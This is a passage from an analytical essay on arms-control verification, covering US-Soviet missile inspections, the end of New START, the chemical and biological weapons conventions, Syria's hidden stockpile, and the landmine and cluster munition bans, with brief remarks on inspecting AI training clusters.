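By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them, more than twice as many as the United States.

### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

The Soviet Union planned to move a new missile, the SS-25, into some of its old SS-20 bases. The SS-25 had a range of 10,500 kilometres, so the INF Treaty allowed it. But both missiles travelled in sealed canisters on truck launchers, and the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might hold an SS-20. The number of warheads could help tell them apart, because an SS-20 had three and an SS-25 had one.

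Plutonium constantly gives off neutrons, many of which pass through the wall of a canister. Three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons from one, so inspectors could learn what they needed without looking inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure:

1. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited two Soviet bases, one for each missile, and measured the neutrons coming from the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
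2. On later visits, inspectors measured every canister from the outside and compared the results with the benchmark.
3. If a reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could then choose one canister at random and have it opened.

If the benchmark for an SS-25 were 100, a reading of 130 would pass, but a reading near 300, which three similar warheads might produce, would not. The Soviet Union could have fooled the detector by removing two warheads from an SS-20, but it would still have faced the random choice of canister. If one of nine canisters held such a missile, inspectors would have had an 11 percent chance of finding it on each visit and about a 45 percent chance over five visits.

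From the measurement, inspectors could learn roughly how many warheads were present but very little about their design. Each visit lasted no more than 24 hours and involved at most ten inspectors. Each side was allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and each used all 60 of its inspections in the first three years.

### Counting warheads under START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, extended inspections to the long-range weapons on which both countries relied most. As Baker points out, they had accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles first, when the stakes were lower. The negotiators took detailed precautions to keep inspectors from spying. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required each side to give the other a sample of its detectors to examine before it first used the equipment. The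 treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission approved an equipment list that included spare batteries, measuring tape and specific models of pocket calculator.

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year each government gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and launchers, with their locations, and it notified the other whenever one moved. Each missile had its own identification number. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check the lists.

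At a missile base, the host first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened its nose. Covers hid the warheads' shape, but the inspectors could count the objects underneath. Because they chose the missile after the declaration, the host risked being caught if any entry was false. If the host said an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could test it with neutron detectors. Sandia Lab News explains that the detectors came from the equipment designed for the INF Treaty. An object that gave off no neutrons above the background level was not nuclear, and the test revealed nothing secret.

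In Coe and Vaynman's terms, these rules raised the chance of detection without letting inspectors learn enough to threaten either country's security. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections under New START. The inspections were less useful against weapons hidden at undeclared sites, although a secret force large enough to matter would have needed bases, crews and test flights that satellites and spies might notice.

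### What the treaties changed

Under START's counting rules, the United States had 10,563 deployed long-range warheads in 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271. The New START limit was about 85 percent lower, though that treaty counted warheads differently. The world's total stock of nuclear warheads fell from roughly 70,000 in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

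Much of this reduction would probably have happened without treaties. In 1991 and 1992 American and Soviet, then Russian, leaders promised to remove thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from service, and both countries made very large cuts without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia could not afford its old arsenal, and the United States had fewer targets. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, which lowered the limits on deployed warheads again, had no inspection system of its own.

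The treaties made more difference at the beginning and the end. The INF Treaty was signed two years before the Berlin Wall fell. Neither side was likely to destroy its missiles while the other kept its own, so a reciprocal agreement was probably necessary, although reaching one also took a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Of the agreements in the series, this one is the most likely to have been decisive.

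New START's effect is easiest to see after US-Russian relations broke down. In September 2022, while Russia was fighting in Ukraine and blaming Washington for arming the Ukrainians, it reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Its missiles had room for hundreds more. The limit evidently affected what Russia deployed, though Moscow also knew that the United States could add warheads of its own.

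That spare capacity was the regime's main means of enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Each country could also load hundreds more onto bombers within days or weeks. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed forces could nearly double. Neither would gain much from exceeding the limits if the other did the same, but each had to be able to see when the other exceeded them.

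### How the agreements ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. The Bush administration wanted defences against small attacks by countries such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which had not yet entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

The INF Treaty lasted until 2019. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later of deploying it. Russia said the missile's range was under 500 kilometres and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, as its terms provided, so the two sides could not settle the dispute by visiting factories and bases. The United States had detected the missile through its own intelligence, but this did not persuade Russia to give it up.

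The pandemic stopped New START inspections in March 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and talks took British and French weapons into account. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it said Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

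Putin proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to New START's limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but Washington had not formally answered when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump wanted a new and better agreement. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

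In August a source told Kommersant that the two governments were not holding a dialogue and that Russia saw no point in new initiatives. The United States has set aside money to reopen submarine launch tubes it closed under New START. Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) cites an NBC report that the Pentagon was working on a strategy that would put more emphasis on short-range nuclear weapons.

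Nobody outside the two governments can say with confidence whether either has passed the old limits. Fakti's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* (2026) reports SIPRI's estimates that Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in January 2026, just before New START expired, while the American figure stayed near 1,770. These estimates are not directly comparable with the treaty's limit of 1,550, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads.

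The Federation of American Scientists thinks inspectors are unlikely to return soon. It discusses a future agreement that would rely on satellites, with each side arranging its forces so that the other could count them. That could work for launchers, but as in 1972, satellites can't see how many warheads a missile carries.

### What leaving cost

For a long time, breaking commitments did not seem to damage a state's reputation badly, since its rival hardly became more reluctant to sign new ones. In 1986 the United States stopped observing SALT II, a 1979 treaty it had never ratified but had generally respected. The Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty the following year. Russia signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002, after Washington announced that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, and signed New START eight years later.

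The best example of a violation that had consequences for the violator is a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. American satellites found it in 1983. The United States said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. This is close to what Guzman's theory predicts, because the Soviet Union stood to lose a future agreement that it wanted, although by then it also had little use for the unfinished radar.

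Russia lost less over the INF missile. It kept the weapon and by 2019 was free to build others like it. SIPRI reports that Russia has since used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine with conventional warheads, and has started building a base for it in Belarus. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Washington research group sceptical of arms control, complains that American governments are usually reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the negotiating process. In this case Washington eventually acted by leaving the treaty, which also freed Russia from its limits.

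The harm may have come later and in other forms. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences. The Quincy Institute describes an argument that the American withdrawals from the Iran deal and the INF Treaty weakened Russian and Chinese trust in Washington. That seems plausible, but the war in Ukraine has damaged relations so much that the effect of the withdrawals is hard to isolate. Putin had demanded an end to American support for Ukraine, but suspending New START did not achieve this, and Russia lost the data it had been receiving about American forces. The United States withheld the data in response to the suspension, and would have done so whatever Russia's reputation.

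### China's absence

SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. By about 2030 it could have at least as many long-range land-based missiles as Russia or the United States. American officials increasingly argue that they must be able to deter Russia and China at once, and that a limit designed for one rival is too low. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends letting the treaty lapse for this reason and because Russia had already stopped implementing it.

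The INF Treaty also left China, the main American rival in Asia, free to build a kind of missile that the United States had given up. The head of American forces in the Pacific told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

The growth of China's arsenal made staying in a two-party regime less attractive, but it does not fully explain the collapse. IGCC's *Taking a Deep Breath After New START Treaty Expiration* points out that Washington and Moscow failed to negotiate a successor during the treaty's first ten years, when China's arsenal was much smaller, and failed again during the five-year extension. Disputes over missile defence, short-range weapons and Ukraine were already obstacles. Trump said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads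 by 2030, its stockpile will be only about a quarter the size of today's American or Russian stockpile.

China says the United States and Russia must cut their arsenals first, while Russia wants future talks to cover Britain and France. Each government can therefore justify its refusal by pointing to another country's weapons, and an arms-limitation treaty among three or five nuclear powers would be new. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders did not announce any talks on limiting arsenals in Shenzhen in November. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with what they had agreed, according to The Korea Times.

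## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors and one without

Unlike the American-Russian treaties, the bans on chemical and biological weapons cover nearly all the world's countries, including the great powers. Both build on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas and germs in war after gas had caused about a million casualties in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate and the Biological Weapons Convention does not, so comparing them can help show what inspectors contribute.

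### A ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons. Governments could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme, partly because his advisers saw little military value in it. Three years later the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. It has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

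The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether work is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to make a vaccine but not a weapon, although the early steps are much the same. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

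The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention deliberately left out inspections. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain that the Soviet Union would have found them unacceptably intrusive. The United States was willing to go without them because it thought the Soviet Union would gain little from cheating.

The Soviet government saw more value in the weapons. Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, whose official texts it kept along with two other governments, it expanded its programme and hid much of it in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

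In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said it suspected a leak from the plant, but no inspector had the right to visit. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian scientists then showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

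The Soviet Union's expansion of its biological weapons programme after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest known case of a state signing an arms-control treaty and then doing more of what the treaty forbade. The chance of detection was low. Secrecy also increased the temptation to cheat, because Soviet officials believed that American research on defences against germs concealed an offensive programme, and the United States had no accepted way to prove otherwise.

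Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but had not ratified it when it began making biological weapons in the 1980s. It filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 war. After the war, UN inspectors had the same sweeping access as the IAEA teams looking for its nuclear programme, but Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for culturing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making the agents, and after Hussein Kamel defected the next month, it admitted putting them into weapons.

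Inspectors can therefore uncover a biological programme, despite the common claim that nobody can verify a ban. But in this case they needed four years, a defector and powers that no undefeated government has accepted.

### The protocol that failed and the talks in 2026

After the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch cheaters and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The talks required consensus, so they stopped.

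Washington was one of several obstacles. Biotechnology companies lobbied strongly against inspections, according to Vaynman and Volpe, and War on the Rocks mentions disputes over export controls. Some importing countries wanted exporters to stop refusing them equipment, while the exporters wanted to keep deciding for themselves whether to sell it.

Members have been discussing verification again since 2022, in a working group that also decides by consensus. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of a draft report by the end of the August session in Geneva, including most of the passage on what future verification talks might cover. They had not settled whether any resulting arrangement could be legally binding, a possibility the United States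 had questioned.

Even if the talks succeeded completely, they would lead to very little inspection. The draft would set up another working group to discuss verification, along with new bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation. The last session opens on 7 December 2026, and a review conference is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

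A government's support for verification can mean very little, since governments can safely call for strict inspections when they expect somebody else to block them. In Russia's case, Interfax (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called in September for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. But Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions.

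### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Members must declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy both. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, check that they do.

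The convention also covers civilian factories, because many ordinary chemicals can be made into a weapon in a few steps. It sorts the most important ones into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

| Schedule | Example | Civilian use | Yearly output that a plant must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none outside research | More than 100 grams |
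| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | More than 1 tonne |
| 3 | Phosgene, a choking gas | Plastics | More than 30 tonnes |

Inspectors usually give declared plants 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 chemicals and five days' notice for Schedule 3. They compare production records with the declaration, check that the equipment suits the stated product and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. If necessary, they take samples.

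The OPCW inspects only a small share of the plants it covers each year. It has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Before the pandemic they made about 240 industrial inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 plants were subject to inspection. At that rate the average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years, though the OPCW visits riskier plants more often. A government could also keep its weapons work out of declared plants, as Iraq and Iran did with their nuclear work.

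Industry had reasons to accept these visits. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies were already used to domestic safety inspectors, and that by the 1990s their technology was mature enough that competitors would learn little from a visit. Companies also helped negotiators write rules to protect their remaining secrets. They would have lost money if their countries had stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members. The American industry warned in 1997 that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate did not ratify the convention. The Biological Weapons Convention has never made it more expensive to stay out.

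### What the inspectors saw destroyed

Eight countries declared chemical weapons stockpiles totaling more than 72,000 tonnes of agent. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Both missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, when the OPCW said that inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

The treaty was not the only cause of this. In 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. But the treaty brought both stocks down to zero, and its inspections meant neither country had to rely on the other's word.

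India is a better test of the treaty's effect. In 1992 it signed a joint declaration with Pakistan promising that neither country would possess chemical weapons. When the convention took effect in 1997, India declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes, which it finished destroying in 2009. India had a hostile neighbour and had kept the weapons secret, so it was giving up something it had wanted. But it was also close to having a tested nuclear arsenal, which made chemical weapons easier to give up.

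### The inspection nobody requests

Routine visits cannot find a plant that a government has not declared. For that, the convention has the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The procedure is fast by the standards of arms control:

1. The accusing state names the site and its evidence. The OPCW's executive council, which has 41 members, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them vote to do so within 12 hours.
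2. The inspectors fly in, and the host must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours. They can watch the traffic leaving it.
3. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may cover sensitive equipment or lock away papers, but it must then offer some other way to show that it is complying.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states tend not to request one when a great power backs the suspected violator. The accuser would have to confront that power too, and could expect little action afterwards.

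A government may also hesitate to request an inspection because it might have to reveal how it knows about the site. A small quantity of agent is easy to move in four or five days, and a team that finds nothing will seem to clear the suspect. The accused government can also retaliate by requesting an inspection in return. The United States weakened the system further in 1998 with a law that lets its president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention allows no such refusal.

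IAEA special inspections have been similarly neglected. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter governments from building anything large. But because every government is reluctant to request one, challenge inspections add much less to the chance of detection than the treaty's text suggests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend that a future AI inspectorate respond automatically to unusual data, so that no government has to make an accusation.

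### Syria's declaration and what it left out

Syria had stayed outside the convention and built up a large stockpile, partly to deter Israel. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held Damascus suburbs. At least 1,144 people died, according to a Syrian monitoring group cited in Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*, and other estimates are higher. The United States prepared air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its weapons instead, and Syria joined the convention in September.

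President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Associated Press (2026) reports that it listed 26 locations. Foreign ships had carried away the last of the declared chemicals by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, and the United States destroyed the most dangerous ones at sea. In a monthly report, the OPCW (2026) says it has since verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

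The threat of force made Syria join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty already defined chemical weapons and had inspectors, so Washington and Moscow did not have to arrange either before the crisis passed. Air strikes alone would probably have destroyed much less of Syria's stockpile.

But Assad's government had held some weapons back. From 2014 its helicopters dropped barrels of chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that Syria did not have to give up, though using it as a weapon is illegal. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the government responsible. Russia then used its veto to end that investigation. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russian objections, to let its staff identify attackers. Its investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three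 attacks on the village of Latamenah.

In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights*. No member had faced this penalty before. It came four years after the Latamenah attacks, and losing its vote in The Hague meant little to a government fighting for survival with Russia's support. American, British and French air strikes in 2018 may have had more influence, since reports of chemical attacks became rare afterwards, but the war was also winding down by then.

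Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors go where they wanted. In May 2026 they found more than 70 undeclared rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and hexamine, a stabiliser that earlier investigators had detected after the Ghouta and Latamenah attacks. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, calls Syria's 2013 declaration "a deliberate fraud". The OPCW had been saying since 2014 that Syria was withholding information, more than a decade before inspectors found these weapons.

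Syria regained its vote in the OPCW on 9 July 2026, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that was probably for making or using chemical weapons, and that Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Russia has not accepted the findings against Assad. Its UN ambassador spoke in September of "reasonable doubts" about them, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

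Syria gave up most of its chemicals under the threat of force and the rest after a change of government. Years of exposure and condemnation in between did not make it disarm. Similarly, Gaddafi's government in Libya joined the convention in 2004 but hid some of its mustard gas, which the next government declared in 2011.

### Nerve agents in Salisbury and gas in Ukraine

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later someone smeared a nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. Britain identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and accused Russian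 military intelligence of the attack. Russia denied it.

Britain asked the OPCW to test the samples, and its laboratories confirmed the identity of the poison without saying who was responsible. Britain did not request a challenge inspection in Russia, where officials could easily have removed a few grams of poison before inspectors arrived. But more than 20 governments together expelled over 100 Russian officials. In 2019 the members of the convention, including Russia, added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect.

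In August 2020 another Novichok nerve agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. German military scientists identified it, and the OPCW confirmed their result. Western governments blamed the Russian state, which again denied involvement. If they are right, losing diplomats and standing after Salisbury did not stop Russia from doing much the same thing two years later.

Allegations from the war in Ukraine concern larger quantities of weaker chemicals. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. OPCW laboratories have since found tear gas in samples from the front, but the reports did not identify who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence services said in 2025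 that Russian use was widespread. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of doing the same.

In 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council. Defenders of weakly enforced treaties hope for this kind of reputational damage, but it has had no visible effect on the battlefield. Dickinson, Arick and Lander Finch (2025), in *How the US and Europe can deter and respond*, expect Russia to keep using chemical weapons in Europe over the next five to ten years and think it less likely to use biological ones.

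### Telling weapons from ordinary industry

Vaynman and Volpe think that technology explains much about which agreements states can reach. One factor they consider is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Warships look different from cargo ships, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax. The other is integration, or how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology may reveal many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

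| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Agreements are easiest, as with missiles in silos | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections, as with warships |
| Military use is hard to recognise | States need intrusive inspections but can accept them, as with nuclear material | States need inspections but cannot accept them, as with anti-satellite weapons |

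A technology can move between these groups, as long-range missiles did. In the early 1960s Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and similar launch pads, so the United States wanted inspections, which Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become much larger, so the SALT negotiators did not need inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 episodes in the history of weapons technology and judged that 23 strongly supported their theory. They place five technologies in the bottom right of the table, which they call a "dead zone". States reached an agreement on only one of the five, biological weapons, and that agreement had no inspectors.

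Their treatment of the two bans is less convincing. They rate modern chemical and biological technology the same, as hard to recognise as weapons, narrow in military use and widespread in civilian industry. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemicals in the same category as nuclear material. If civilian industry determines the category, chemicals belong in the dead zone too, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is a large exception. If military use determines it, biology belongs with nuclear material, and negotiators should have been able to agree on inspections for biological weapons.

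Vaynman and Volpe resolve this by looking at how governments and companies argued at the time. In the chemical talks, the military interest in inspections outweighed industry's mild worries. In the biological talks, companies had valuable new discoveries to protect, and their objections counted for more. This is a good account of what happened, but it relies on how much an inspected company stands to lose, which the two ratings leave out. Chemical plants were at least as common as biotechnology laboratories, but they had fewer secrets left.

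The account also fits 2001 better than 1972. When the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, scientists had not yet developed the basic technique of genetic engineering, and there was hardly a biotechnology industry to protect. The Soviet refusal of inspections and American indifference to the weapons are enough to explain why the treaty did not include inspections. Moscow accepted them in the chemical talks only in 1987, under Gorbachev. A biological treaty written that year might well have included them.

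### How much did inspectors change?

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| International inspectors | None | About 100 |
| Weapons destroyed under the treaty's inspections | None | More than 72,000 tonnes |
| Governments found to have hidden weapons or programmes | Soviet Union, Iraq | Syria, Libya |
| Confirmed use by a government in war since the treaty took effect | None | Syria |

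The chemical ban, which has inspectors, has the better record on stockpiles, but governments have used chemical weapons more often than biological ones. This suggests that inspectors are not the main reason governments obey these bans. Governments have most likely used gas more because it is more useful to an army. It works within minutes and can drive people out of cellars and trenches, while germs take days to act and may infect the attacker's own side. Guthrie credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading. The convention probably helped governments that had already lost interest in germs to stay that way, but the Soviet programme shows that it could do little about a government that wanted them.

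Inspectors helped in other ways. They gave the United States and Russia each confidence that the other was destroying its stockpile, and they established within months that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They can also clear an innocent government, which the biological treaty has no good way of doing. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour, with three members against and ten abstaining. Russia did not withdraw the accusation, and other governments had no standing body of inspectors whose findings they could cite against it.

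The chemical ban therefore has inspectors partly because of the conditions that made it workable. Governments accepted inspections where industry had little to hide and both superpowers wanted an agreement. The inspectors then had an effect of their own, mostly on what other governments knew, but they could not stop a determined violator with a powerful ally.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems look alike and both are spreading widely. They suggest that governments might do better to restrict the use of AI than its development, as the Geneva Protocol did with chemical and biological weapons. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. An article in War on the Rocks offers somewhat more hope about the largest training runs, because a cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs a great deal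 of power and is much easier to find than a fermenter. Inspecting what the cluster is doing is harder. The companies that own such clusters have valuable secrets and strong competitors, which makes them more like the biotechnology firms that fought inspections in the 1990s than the chemical firms that accepted them.

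## Landmines and cluster munitions: bans without the great powers

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions have no inspectors and no penalties for members that break them. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined either treaty. Concern for reputation is therefore almost the only outside pressure on a government that wants these weapons, and the two treaties come closer than any other arms agreements to testing the effect of that pressure alone.

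Antipersonnel mines explode when somebody steps on them or comes close. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters small bomblets, many of which lie unexploded until a farmer or a child disturbs them. Mines killed or injured about 25,000 people a year around 1999, according to Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026).

### Negotiating without a veto

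Governments first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed to restrict how armies use mines but not to ban them. That October, at the end of a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997.

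Axworthy's invitation set the goal of a total ban before anyone had agreed on a text, and governments had to endorse that goal to take full part in the talks. At the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, delegates could settle disagreements by a two-thirds majority. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition founded by six non-governmental groups in 1992, attended and could speak. The United States asked for exceptions for South Korea and for its anti-tank systems that include antipersonnel mines. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999.

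Norway used the same method for cluster munitions after talks under the 1980 convention stalled in 2006. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 adopted one in Dublin in May 2008. It took effect in August 2010.

Governments that opposed a ban could not veto it because the negotiations allowed decisions by vote, but they could still refuse to join. The result was a strict text without some important countries. Soldiers may still use mines that they set off themselves by remote control, and mines designed to destroy vehicles. Members of the cluster munitions convention may fight alongside allies that use the weapon, a concession that many American allies wanted.

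### A private network that watches governments

Members of both treaties must report every year to the United Nations on their stockpiles and what they have done to carry out the treaty. Since nobody has the power to check these reports on the spot, the campaigners set up their own monitoring network in 1998, now called the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) describes it as "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". Its researchers work mostly from public information. For example, they have searched Indian government tenders for mine components and asked South Korea's defence ministry each year whether any company there made mines. In 2025, for the first time in several years, the ministry did not answer.

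Ukraine's case shows why an independent check is useful. Ukraine declared in its official report for 2024 that nobody makes antipersonnel mines in the country. But the Monitor's researchers found social media posts in which a Ukrainian group raised money to produce 10,000 mines with 3D printers, for drones to drop.

The network has more trouble when governments dispute the facts. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member of the Mine Ban Treaty, of laying new mines that had maimed Thai soldiers on their border. Cambodia replied that the mines were old. A British mine expert, judging from photographs, thought they had been laid a few months earlier at most. Thailand used a treaty procedure to demand an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and Cambodia answered in October. More than a year after the first explosion, the Monitor had still not confirmed who was right, according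 to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Investigators with access to both sides of the border could probably have settled the dispute much sooner.

Only about half the members of the cluster munitions convention regularly file their yearly reports, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

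### What members gave up

Treaty members have destroyed very large numbers of landmines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), and of cluster munitions, according to Handicap International.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Members that finished destroying stockpiles | 94 | 42 |
| Weapons destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, holding 179 million bomblets |
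| Members with stockpiles they should have destroyed | Greece and Ukraine | None declared |
| Use by members | Ukraine; Cambodia accused | None confirmed since 2008 |

Production fell too. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and by 2025 as many as 40 had stopped, 36 of them members.

Most of these governments probably had little use for the weapons, so the totals are weaker evidence of the treaties' effect than a few harder cases. Finland had planned to use mines to slow an invasion across its long border with Russia. It joined the treaty only in 2012, one of the last two European Union countries to do so, and then destroyed about a million mines. Britain had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and went to the 2008 Dublin conference hoping to keep some of them. Under pressure at home and from other delegations, its government agreed there to give them all up. Neither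 country faced inspections or sanctions, yet both gave up a weapon their armed forces had wanted. This is good evidence that disapproval from friendly governments and voters can change a decision.

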